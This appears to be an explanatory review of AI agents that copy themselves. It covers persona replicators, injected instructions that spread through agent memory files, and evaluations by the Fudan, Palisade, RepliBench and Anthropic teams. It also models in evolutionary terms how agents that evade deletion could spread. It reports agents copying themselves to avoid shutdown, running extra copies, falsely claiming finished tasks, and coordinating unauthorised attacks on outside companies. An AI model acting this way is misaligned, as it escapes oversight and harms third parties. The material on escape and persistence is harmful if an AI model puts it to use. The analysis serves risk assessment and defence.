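Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much the success rate improves with group size. In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent, half the rate needed for growth. With β = 0.035, doubling the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2 per cent. The success rate reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents, and beyond that number the population grows. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect, after a biologist who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

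The figure of 463 is unreliable because it depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this task. If β is half as large, the threshold rises to about 13,400 agents, and if β is twice as large, it falls to 86. The model also assumes that computing power never runs short and that the fraction of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, although a large population should be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and do not claim that any present population is near a threshold. Even with these doubts, they are right that a safe result with 16 agents does not show that 10,000 would be safe. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16.

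Writing such an equation requires deciding what counts as an agent. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help add more. A copy of the weights on a disk doesn't count, and a controller with ten assistants counts once if they act as one system. If the agents persuade another agent that was already running to join them, it counts as an addition even though nothing was copied.

### What does the agent copy?

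*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives the strictest definition, which requires an agent to deploy a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, its application code and the software environment in which they run. Such a replica resembles a worm because it is self-contained and can move from machine to machine, but it is much bigger. The larger model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes, whereas Slammer fitted into one packet. The replica also needs suitable GPUs, which only a small share of the servers an intruder can reach over the Internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

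A complete replica is also the version most like an organism. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, points out that living things draw energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue goals assigned by others. Spafford had objected that computer viruses have no metabolism, since the computer spends the energy. An agent that earned money to pay for its own computing would partly meet that objection, because it would be obtaining the power it runs on. But it would still depend on people to build the chips and keep the data centres running.

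The scaffold and memory are much smaller than the weights, and they determine whether a copy carries on the original's work. A fresh copy of the weights has no record of the plan, the accounts or the passwords. In 2023, METR's agents often failed because they delegated a job to a new instance of the model without giving it the login details it needed. If the memory is copied too, the new agent starts with everything the original had recorded, whereas no animal passes its memories on to its young. But defenders can cancel stolen passwords and payment accounts, which can disable every copy if they all use the same ones.

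### Personas that run on someone else's model

An agent may not need to copy its weights to reproduce. OpenClaw is free software that turns a commercial model into an agent that keeps working in the background. A few text files define the agent's identity. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the Bau Lab, a university research group that runs several of these agents, describes one such file, named SOUL.md. It sets out the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

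The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax pointed out in *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) that these files total only about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of the weights of the larger model in Air and colleagues' test. In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud company where she has an account. While she sleeps, BobClaw rents a server with her login, downloads OpenClaw from its public website, copies its own text files across and starts the new agent. The two agents have the same personality and instructions, and both use the same model, which has not moved.

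According to eggsyntax, the agent most resembles a computer virus, because its files can do nothing without a host. In one respect, though, it is more like a customer than an infection, since it doesn't alter the model and the company that runs the model charges for each request. That company can cut off every copy that relies on its models, which nobody could do to the Jerusalem virus. Hosting companies can shut down the servers, and banks can block the cards, although cryptocurrency is harder to stop. Defenders might also find a flaw in the agent software and use it to disable the copies.

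These defences weaken if the agent can switch to another provider or disguise its requests among millions of ordinary ones. They weaken further if it can use an open-weight model, because no provider can then cut it off. When eggsyntax wrote, only the most advanced models could keep such an agent working for long, so a handful of companies could have stopped most of these agents. Open-weight models have kept improving since. Eggsyntax expected these agents to be less dangerous than ones that copy their own weights, but to appear sooner because they require less skill.

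Other personas rely on people to spread them. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds of accounts on Reddit. From about April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had "awakened". The personas they described had a lot in common, including a fascination with spirals. Users then posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer records meant to restore a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked.

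Lopez called these personas parasites when they harmed the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. One reader objected that a parasite's host does not usually volunteer, whereas many of these users may have thought they were helping a conscious being in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists. The reader compared the post to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that good intentions don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling.

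The reader has the stronger argument about how to stop the spread. Predicting which prompts people will pass on requires knowing why they pass them on, and a person who acts from a false belief, unlike an infected ant, can change their mind when somebody explains how chatbots work. Lopez's evidence shows that a recognisable pattern existed, but Lopez gathered the cases by hand and couldn't tell how common they were among ChatGPT's users.

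*Persona Parasitology* takes the biology more seriously, identifying the replicator as the underlying pattern of text and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona can be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it does harm, so users cannot judge the risk by how kind the chatbot seems. The essay recommends that companies keep such text out of their training data and re-examine the features that let chatbots remember past conversations. Lopez's timeline partly supports this focus on companies, since the phenomenon cooled in August 2025 when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company brought the model back within days after users protested.

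Text can also spread between agents without a human passing it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied agents that store notes in files and read them again later. A malicious instruction that gets into such a file can make the agent copy it to places where other agents will read it. By Spafford's test, this is closer to a virus than to the worm of the paper's title, because the text does nothing until a host agent reads it. Remedies include locking the files that hold an agent's basic instructions and restricting what the agent may do after it has read something from an untrusted source.

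### Handing the task to a different model

An agent could also keep a job going by handing it to a very different model. Air and colleagues had closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI break into a machine and install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because the closed models had no access to their own weights. This was not strictly self-replication, since the installed model had different weights from the one that installed it. The distinction would matter little to someone whose server now hosted a hostile agent.

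An agent may be able to spread without installing anything. In an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, agents working inside the company set up a message board, used it to share vulnerabilities they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as a case of agents recruiting others that were already running. This is more like a gang taking on new members, and no virus, worm or organism spreads this way. A defender who searched for copied files would find none.

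| What passes to the new agent | Compared with a virus or worm | Compared with an organism | Where a defender could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the scaffold | Self-contained like a worm, but far larger | Might earn its own keep, but needs hardware that people make | The developer's network, then cloud companies and owners of GPU servers |
| Scaffold and memory | Like a virus, does nothing until a model runs it | Inherits everything the original recorded | Passwords, keys and payment accounts |
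| Persona or prompt | Like a virus, needs a host, but may pay for it | Resembles a parasite if it harms the people who spread it | The company that runs the model, and hosting companies |
| The task alone | Unlike either, since no code has to move | Closer to recruitment than to reproduction | Accounts and channels through which agents communicate |

### What the word "reproduce" leaves out

Agents can do serious harm without copying themselves. The agents in the OpenAI incident attacked other companies from the data centre where their developer had put them. An agent that has its owner's credit card and email password can empty an account or send convincing fraudulent emails. A test of whether an agent can copy itself would not reveal these risks.

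Nearly all the copying of AI systems is also authorised. Lopez estimated that users started about 15.8 billion conversations with GPT-4o between April and early August 2025, each of which was a separate instance in Lopez's sense. The total number of instances is therefore a poor measure of danger. The number of unsupervised instances is more useful, and ordinary carelessness can increase it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep running, spending money and taking actions for which the organisation is still responsible. It recommends limiting the number of agents running and their total spending; enforcing the spending limit requires no knowledge of AI.

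The word also draws attention away from the people who launch such systems, much as talk of infection once drew it away from virus authors. Air and colleagues distinguish criminals or governments deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent from an agent starting to replicate on its own initiative. They judge that deliberate release faces fewer obstacles, because a human attacker can choose an open-weight model, pay for the first machines and remove the training that makes the model refuse. Some people may do it for the thrill, and eggsyntax mentions a young entrepreneur who wants to release self-replicating agents for that reason. If an agent can earn more than it costs to run, its owner also has a commercial motive to rent more machines and keep the profit, with no need for the agent to escape.

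### The missing off switch

None of these objections weakens the best reason for thinking about replication, which is that a population can outlast every attempt to remove it. Air and colleagues write that once agents are replicating outside the infrastructure where they started, there is "no single off switch". Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and removing any given copy. If there are 1,000 copies on unrelated machines, the chance of removing every one is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and any survivor can start replicating again. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each copy, defenders would still miss at least one nearly two times in three.

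Computer security has a precedent for software that returns after a shutdown. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a criminal malware network, and arrested people connected with it. eggsyntax notes that it was spreading again within a year. Emotet could not write new code or find itself a new source of income. Segerie expects a capable agent to become "like an endemic virus", always present somewhere. He argues that even restarting every machine at a large cloud company would not help if individuals could download the model and launch it again.

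The obstacles that make this kind of reproduction unlikely today are shrinking, as capable models get smaller and more organisations buy GPUs. The concern holds even if human attackers are involved, because a worm can keep spreading after its author goes to prison, and an agent that earned enough to cover its own running costs would not need its author at all. Since the threat is easy to prevent and very hard to reverse, it deserves attention before anyone has seen it happen.

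The argument is strongest for agents that carry their own weights or run on open-weight models. The calculation with 1,000 copies assumes that defenders have to find each one separately. If all the copies depend on one company's model, that company can stop them all at once, as long as they cannot switch to another model.

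## What do tests of AI self-replication show?

In 2024 Google and OpenAI tested leading models on tasks related to self-replication and reported the lowest level of risk. But that December a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two weaker models, which anyone can download, had copied themselves. According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 made a live, separate copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90 per cent.

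Both findings can be correct, because the researchers set different tasks. Google and OpenAI tested separate skills that a model would need to spread on its own, and their models lacked several. The Fudan team asked an agent to make one complete copy of itself on the computer it was already using. Later tests differ just as much, so their success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had to copy, whether anyone told it to, and what obstacles it faced.

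### Separate steps or the whole job

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family the agent signs up with a simulated cloud company, and in another it moves a model's weights to a different server past defences of varying strength. The best model the institute tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it scored above 50 per cent in nine families.

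The score is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This measure is suitable for early warning, but a model can score well on a task that it fails nearly every time. For example, a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts scores 52 per cent, because its chance of failing all ten is 0.93^10, or 48 per cent.

An agent outside the laboratory would also have to complete the stages in order. If it has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages, it will complete all four one time in 16 (0.5^4). It could try again after failing to rent a server, but a failed attempt to steal weights might alert the developer. This is why the institute relies more on low scores than on high ones.

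Low scores can also be misleading. Some models reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, and others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. A criminal who retrained such a model to stop refusing might get it to complete more of the tasks than it did in testing. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests have also risen, from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in its December 2025 report, though still in simplified settings.

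In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan researchers Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the whole replication process, giving each of 32 AI systems ten trials. They told each agent to replicate but not how. The agent had to log in to a target, transfer its code and weights, start the model there and then start the scaffold. A trial counted as a success if the new model and scaffold were both running and answered requests, and the copy could keep working if the original stopped.

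Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves. The success rate rose with the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model's weights, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The smaller model therefore counts among the eleven because it succeeded once in ten trials. One success is enough to show that a model can replicate itself, but ten trials are too few to rank one system against another. The two models in the 2024 study also had ten trials each, and succeeded in five and nine of them. If they had been equally able, a gap at least that wide would still have occurred by chance about one time in seven.

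Pan and colleagues mainly chose models whose weights they could download, because under their definition a copy that still relied on a developer's servers would not count as separate.

### Is copying a model trivial?

Sceptics were unimpressed by the first Fudan study. An agent needed about 30 steps, most of them ordinary commands for copying files, starting programs and checking that they were running. One trial failed because the agent shut down its own process. A programmer could write a script to do the same job without AI, and von Neumann had considered mere copying trivial in 1948.

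The sceptics are right that a script can do the copying, but a script stops when a problem arises that its author did not plan for. In the 2025 study, the target had only basic software, so the agent had to find out what was missing and install it. Pan and colleagues also tried targets with restricted network access or too little disk space, and report some successes. One way to settle the argument would be to run a fixed script on the same targets and count how often an agent succeeds where the script fails. If the script did just as well, the test would be evidence only that the agent can enter commands.

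The Fudan tests also left out much of what makes spreading hard in the real world, since the agent had access to the target from the start. In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research in Berkeley made their agents break into a machine, install a working model on it and pass the task on to that model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the trend was the most important result. Within 12 months the success rate had risen from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's.

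Air and colleagues planted flaws in the target machines and gave them hardware that could run the model. Their result shows that an agent can often find and use an existing flaw, but not how many ordinary servers have both a flaw and a suitable GPU. It is less doubtful that ordinary servers have flaws an agent can use now that OpenAI's agents have attacked outside companies, whose systems nobody had prepared for a test. It is still unclear how many of those servers have a suitable GPU.

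An AI agent could also differ most from an older worm in how it breaks into machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it meets and runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over. Administrators could stop WannaCry by patching the flaw it relied on, but they would have to patch many more to stop a worm that can switch to another flaw. A successful test of this ability should therefore worry them more than a successful test of copying.

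### Which model ends up on the new machine?

Opus 4.6, which scored 81 per cent, was installing Qwen rather than a copy of itself, and Qwen carries out every break-in after the first. The score for Opus therefore matters only at the start, and how fast such a population grows depends on how good Qwen is at breaking in and copying itself.

Air and colleagues also tested Qwen on its own. In one run, a version with 27 billion parameters spread through machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. They stopped the experiment after three stages, while the last copy was still running. This run fits the strict definition of self-replication much better than the 81 per cent result does, because each copy was the same model as the one that sent it. But it was a single demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often such chains of copies break.

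### Who asked for the copies?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the agent to replicate. They were measuring capability, which is what a model can do when asked, not propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. Capability tests are the right way to estimate what a criminal could do with a model, because a criminal would also instruct it to replicate. In the first Fudan study, neither model ever refused. But an agent copying itself on request is no evidence that it would do so against its developer's wishes.

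Pan and colleagues tried to address that question more directly. In one scenario, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it found signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. A few successful runs show that this can happen, but they are little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. In a separate scenario, the researchers told the agent to avoid being shut down, so when it succeeded it was partly following instructions.

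In 2025 Boxuan Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how inclined AI agents are to replicate themselves. They gave agents based on 21 models realistic jobs in running a computer service, such as adjusting the number of running copies to match demand. Some settings also included a threat of termination. The team recorded how often an agent ran more copies than the job needed, and how many more. By their scoring, more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency to replicate out of control.

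This is useful evidence because nobody told the agents to make the extra copies. But making copies was already part of the job, so an agent could score badly just by misjudging demand. A human manager can likewise hire too many staff by mistake, without trying to take over the company. Shutdown experiments more directly address the separate question of why a threat of termination might change an agent's behaviour.

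### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked whether an agent could spread without GPU servers. Their post of 12 October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes experiments with the sort of cheap, badly secured devices that people have at home.

In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. This is a good answer to the objection that a script could do the job, since the script's author would have to prepare for every type in advance.

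Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held one piece. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 1,400 an hour. An agent that had to write 50,000 tokens to copy itself would need about a day and a half, not counting time spent reading. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect the number of such replicators to take days to double.

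The copying test used a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with a worm placed on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. Only one of the open-weight models tested completed the whole cycle. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from under 30 per cent to over 99 per cent.

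Zhou and Freeman state the main limits of their test. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was too big to run on the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

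The separate server is the more serious limit. Zhou and Freeman warn of a replicator with no central point to switch off, but switching off that server would have stopped this one. The experiments also do not show that a single model can both spread and run on the devices. GLM-5.2 could spread but could not run on them, while Gemma ran on television boxes but was not required to spread.

#### The forecast for the end of 2026

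Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

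A model's success rate can jump suddenly because a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Suppose that copying takes 30 steps and that any mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 91 per cent of the time completes 6 per cent of its attempts (0.91^30), while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 74 per cent. This may be part of what happened to Anthropic's models in the Palisade tests.

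An AI model may also make the job easier for later copies by leaving them notes, whereas a conventional worm passes on only what its author gave it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left such notes, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

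Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2 in the test, it would still have to do the same work on slow hardware, where each mistake could cause hours of delay, and find enough real devices it could break into. Saxton ran a much more modest test, putting a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights at home. The model followed most of the rules and passed six of eight checks, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. Saxton had not connected it to any real switches. Small models with more parameters make fewer such errors, but a replicator running on television boxes would have nobody watching to correct the ones it made.

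#### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the post's conclusions. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that he saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the experiments. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers explicitly told the agents to spread, and that they had "deliberately left unauthenticated" the route into the target machines. He concluded that they had engineered the experiment to succeed and that it still failed to support the headline.

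Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 did not reproduce, since its weights never left the server, and that entering an unsecured machine isn't hacking. The objection that the model was told to spread is weaker. Earlier worms spread because people programmed them to, and a criminal could give an AI agent the same instruction. Unsecured machines also exist outside laboratories. In 2018 a worm that mined cryptocurrency spread among Android phones and television boxes that accepted connections without a login.

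The experiment was easy, but that is not a fault in itself. An easy test gives an upper bound on what models can do, which is most useful when it is low, as it was for the small models. Even with no login to get past, they could not complete the job in October 2026. That is reassuring about the models of the time, and Kurtzer could have used it to support his case. But the experiment can't establish how a later model would fare against protected devices.

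The Dispute Index records similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in capability. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. The Mirai malware gives this view some support. In 2016 it took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders without any AI, mostly because their owners had never changed the factory passwords.

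The remedy is not very new either. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic recommended strengthening systems to make it harder for agents to spread. A manufacturer that closes an open port or sets a different password on every device also protects against ordinary malware, so the advice is worth following even if Anthropic's forecast is wrong.

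The slow speed could also help defenders. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, going from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, or two months. Warnings and clean-up campaigns, which came too late for Slammer, would have time to work if somebody noticed the infection and the owners of cheap television boxes could be persuaded to act.

### The tests compared

| Test | What counts as a copy | Did researchers ask for copies? | How much of the job | Targets | What success would imply |
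|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Varies by task; in one, a model and agent that can repeat the task | Yes | Separate tasks | Simulated services and test machines | The model has some of the abilities it would need |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | The agent's own model and scaffold, running independently | Yes, in the main test | End to end | Isolated environments on one server, with access provided | The agent can install itself where it has access |
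| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Another running copy of the agent | No, but managing copies could be part of the job | A realistic work task | An imitation of a working computer service | The agent tends to run more copies than it should |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen and its scaffold, whichever model did the installing | Yes | End to end, including the break-in | Machines with planted flaws and suitable hardware | The agent can spread a model to vulnerable GPU servers |
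| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | The worm and a small working model, but not the model in charge | Yes | End to end, with no login to get past | Eight imitation Android devices | A model this capable could spread among open devices if it were small enough to run on them |

### Is "did it reproduce?" a good pass mark?

Reporting only whether an AI self-replicated leaves out most of what a defender needs to know. The Fudan team reported self-replication in 2024 after an agent copied files on a computer it was already using, while Air and colleagues reported it in 2026 after agents broke into unfamiliar machines. Because the term could describe both results, a company that had promised to stop work as soon as a model "self-replicated" could have argued for years about whether that had happened.

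Crawley and Tanaka's equation compares the agents gained with the agents lost, which suggests that it would be better to measure both. End-to-end tests measure the gains, but the Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic researchers did not have a security team hunt down the copies, so their success rates don't measure losses.

How long each attempt takes matters as much as the success rate. Suppose an attempt adds one copy 80 per cent of the time. If it takes an hour, defenders have to remove more than 80 per cent of the existing copies every hour to shrink the population, but if it takes three days, they have three days to remove the same share. The defences needed against two agents with the same success rate could therefore be very different, and an evaluator who publishes only that rate leaves out information needed to plan them.

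#### Persistence and recovery

A test of persistence would start where the end-to-end tests stopped. Evaluators could release agents in a closed network, give defenders an ordinary company's tools, and count the copies left after a week. RepliBench includes tasks on persistence, such as building a system to control a network of machines. But setting up such a system according to a fixed plan is much easier than keeping it running while somebody tries to dismantle it.

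To test recovery, which concerns the defenders more than the agent, evaluators would measure how long it takes to get the machines working again and whether they stay clean. They could also remove one thing at a time that the copies depend on, such as a password, a payment account or a server, and count how many copies stop. Agents that all depend on one server would be far easier to stop than agents that run their own weights, even though both might pass a test of self-replication equally easily.

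#### Damage

Copying tests also don't measure the harm agents can do without copying themselves, as in the OpenAI incident. A test of damage would put a single agent in a simulated company network and measure how much it could steal, break or spend in a fixed time. Evaluators could combine the result with estimates of how many copies there might be and how long each would last, because a thousand copies that send spam for a day may do less harm than one that has access to a hospital's records for a month.

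The copying test is still worth keeping as an early warning, though not as a measure of how much damage an agent would do. Evaluators who test for damage directly have to guess which kinds to look for, and they will guess wrong for some agents. A working copy on a new machine is easier to recognise, whatever the agent later uses it for. It can also appear before any damage, while there is still time to act.

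More realistic tests would be hard to run. The AI Security Institute listed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work, and said that the complexity of real systems makes such tests a significant challenge. Evaluators also have to keep agents inside the test network, which becomes harder as the agents improve.

All computer viruses could reproduce, so in the 1990s Kephart and White measured the average size of an incident rather than whether a virus could reproduce. The equivalent for AI agents would be the average number of machines an agent reaches before an ordinary security team stops it. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, that number would also show whether defences were improving.

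## Would AI systems that copy themselves evolve?

Programs can multiply without changing. Every copy of Cohen's simple virus was the same, so later copies were no harder to detect than the first. Agents that evolved would be more dangerous, because those that survived each attempt to remove them would pass on whatever had helped them survive. Some biologists and AI researchers expect such agents soon, while others think that people's control over AI development prevents them from emerging. They disagree about who controls the copying, where differences between copies would come from, and whether competition between companies counts as natural selection.

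### The conditions for natural selection

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes three conditions for evolution by natural selection that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 and that biologists often start from. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these respects. None of the conditions mentions genes or cells, so software can meet them.

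Populations can meet these conditions to different degrees, so the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes "paradigmatic" cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. In a paradigmatic case, copying is accurate but not perfect, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Small changes tend to have small effects, so a population can improve step by step. Boudry and Friederich place most computer viruses among the marginal cases because they have no source of mutation. Spafford had reached a similar conclusion in 1994, when he found that programmers made the changes to viruses.

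### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation in the early 1970s that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that amounts to

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Eₛ(z′ − z)

- z is the trait of interest. Here it is 1 for a system that tends to evade deletion and 0 for any other, so the average, z̄, is the share of systems with the trait.
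- Δz̄ is the change in that share from one generation to the next.
- f is a system's fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves, and f̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov is the covariance. It is positive if systems with the trait leave more copies than the rest, and negative if they leave fewer.
- z′ is the average value of the trait among a system's copies, so z′ − z measures how far the copies differ from the original.
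- Eₛ is an average over all the systems, in which each one counts in proportion to the copies it leaves.

Suppose that 10 of 100 systems tend to evade deletion and leave two copies each, while the other 90 leave one each. The copies then replace the originals. Now 20 of 110 systems have the trait, so its share has risen from 10 to about 18 per cent. In the equation, f̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.1 × 2/1.1 − 0.1, or 0.082. The second term is zero because every copy is faithful. If this continues, the ratio of systems with the trait to those without it doubles each generation, and the trait's share reaches 78 per cent after five generations.

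If all 100 systems are identical and copy themselves exactly, both terms are zero, and the population's traits stay the same however many copies the systems make. Faulty inheritance can also cancel the effect of selection. If half of the evaders' copies lose the trait, perhaps because each new installation restores the original settings, only 10 of the 110 copies, or 9 per cent, have it. The second term is then −0.091, which outweighs the 0.082 from selection.

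People can reverse the sign of the covariance by choosing which systems to keep. If staff test the systems and keep one copy for every two evaders, but one for each of the other systems, the trait falls to 5 of 95 systems, or about 5 per cent.

The share of evaders can rise even without copying. If staff try to delete all 100 systems, and the 10 evaders survive along with half of the other 90, evaders make up 10 of the remaining 55, which is 18 per cent again. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that such a process can count as Darwinian evolution. In this example, though, deletion only removes some of the existing systems. Systems better at evasion than any of the original ones can appear only if something introduces new variants.

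### Does market competition count as natural selection?

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions even if no AI system ever copies itself. Companies and users adapt agents to different tasks, which creates variation. Some designs do better than others, and companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones.

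To show which traits would spread this way, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better, and companies that want to beat their rivals will adopt agents like it. He expects deception, the pursuit of power and resistance to deactivation to spread for similar reasons. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them. It might also happen fast, since many generations of AI could pass within minutes.

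He calls these traits "selfish" in a broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because that reduces human control.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Hendrycks bases his expectation of selfishness on wild organisms, whose reproduction nobody plans. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse him of starting with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding and drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. This objection is sound because the three conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but which ones spread depends on what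 the people doing the choosing reward.

Boudry and Friederich think those people will often reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security, and the settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well, but they argue that this makes AI harder to regulate without giving selfish systems any particular advantage.

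The comparison with airlines is imperfect because passengers bear the risk themselves and hear about crashes, whereas the owner of an agent that quietly breaks the law may profit while someone else is harmed. Suppose that rule-breaking agents would leave 1.1 copies for every copy that an honest agent leaves. Rule-breaking then declines if people catch and delete more than about 9 per cent of the rule-breakers' copies in each generation (1.1 × 0.91 is almost exactly 1), and spreads if they catch fewer. Hendrycks's prediction is therefore most plausible for misconduct that is profitable and hard to detect, and least plausible for failures that customers notice.

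### Who controls the copying?

Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. In their view, domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI for lethality much as some breeders produce fighting dogs. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would have gone feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could gravely endanger people.

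The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in "Evolvable AI", published in PNAS in April 2026. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success in a "breeder" scenario. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception even among very simple systems. Experiments with digital organisms support this expectation. In one called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs.

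They think the line between the two scenarios is easier to cross than Boudry and Friederich do, partly because any imperfect control will select for the ability to escape it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. If a scanner checks 10,000 agents, of which 100 can evade it, and removes 99 per cent of the others, 100 evaders and 99 others remain. The population has shrunk by 98 per cent, but the share of evaders has risen from 1 per cent to about half. If the survivors keep copying themselves and their copies inherit the ability, the next scan will remove only about half of them. This is a good reason to keep agents from going feral, but it is not evidence that any have done so.

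They also object that breeding AI differs from breeding cattle. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect their control over the herd, whereas developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent can run commands and use the Internet. He argues more convincingly that greater ability does not by itself create a motive to escape.

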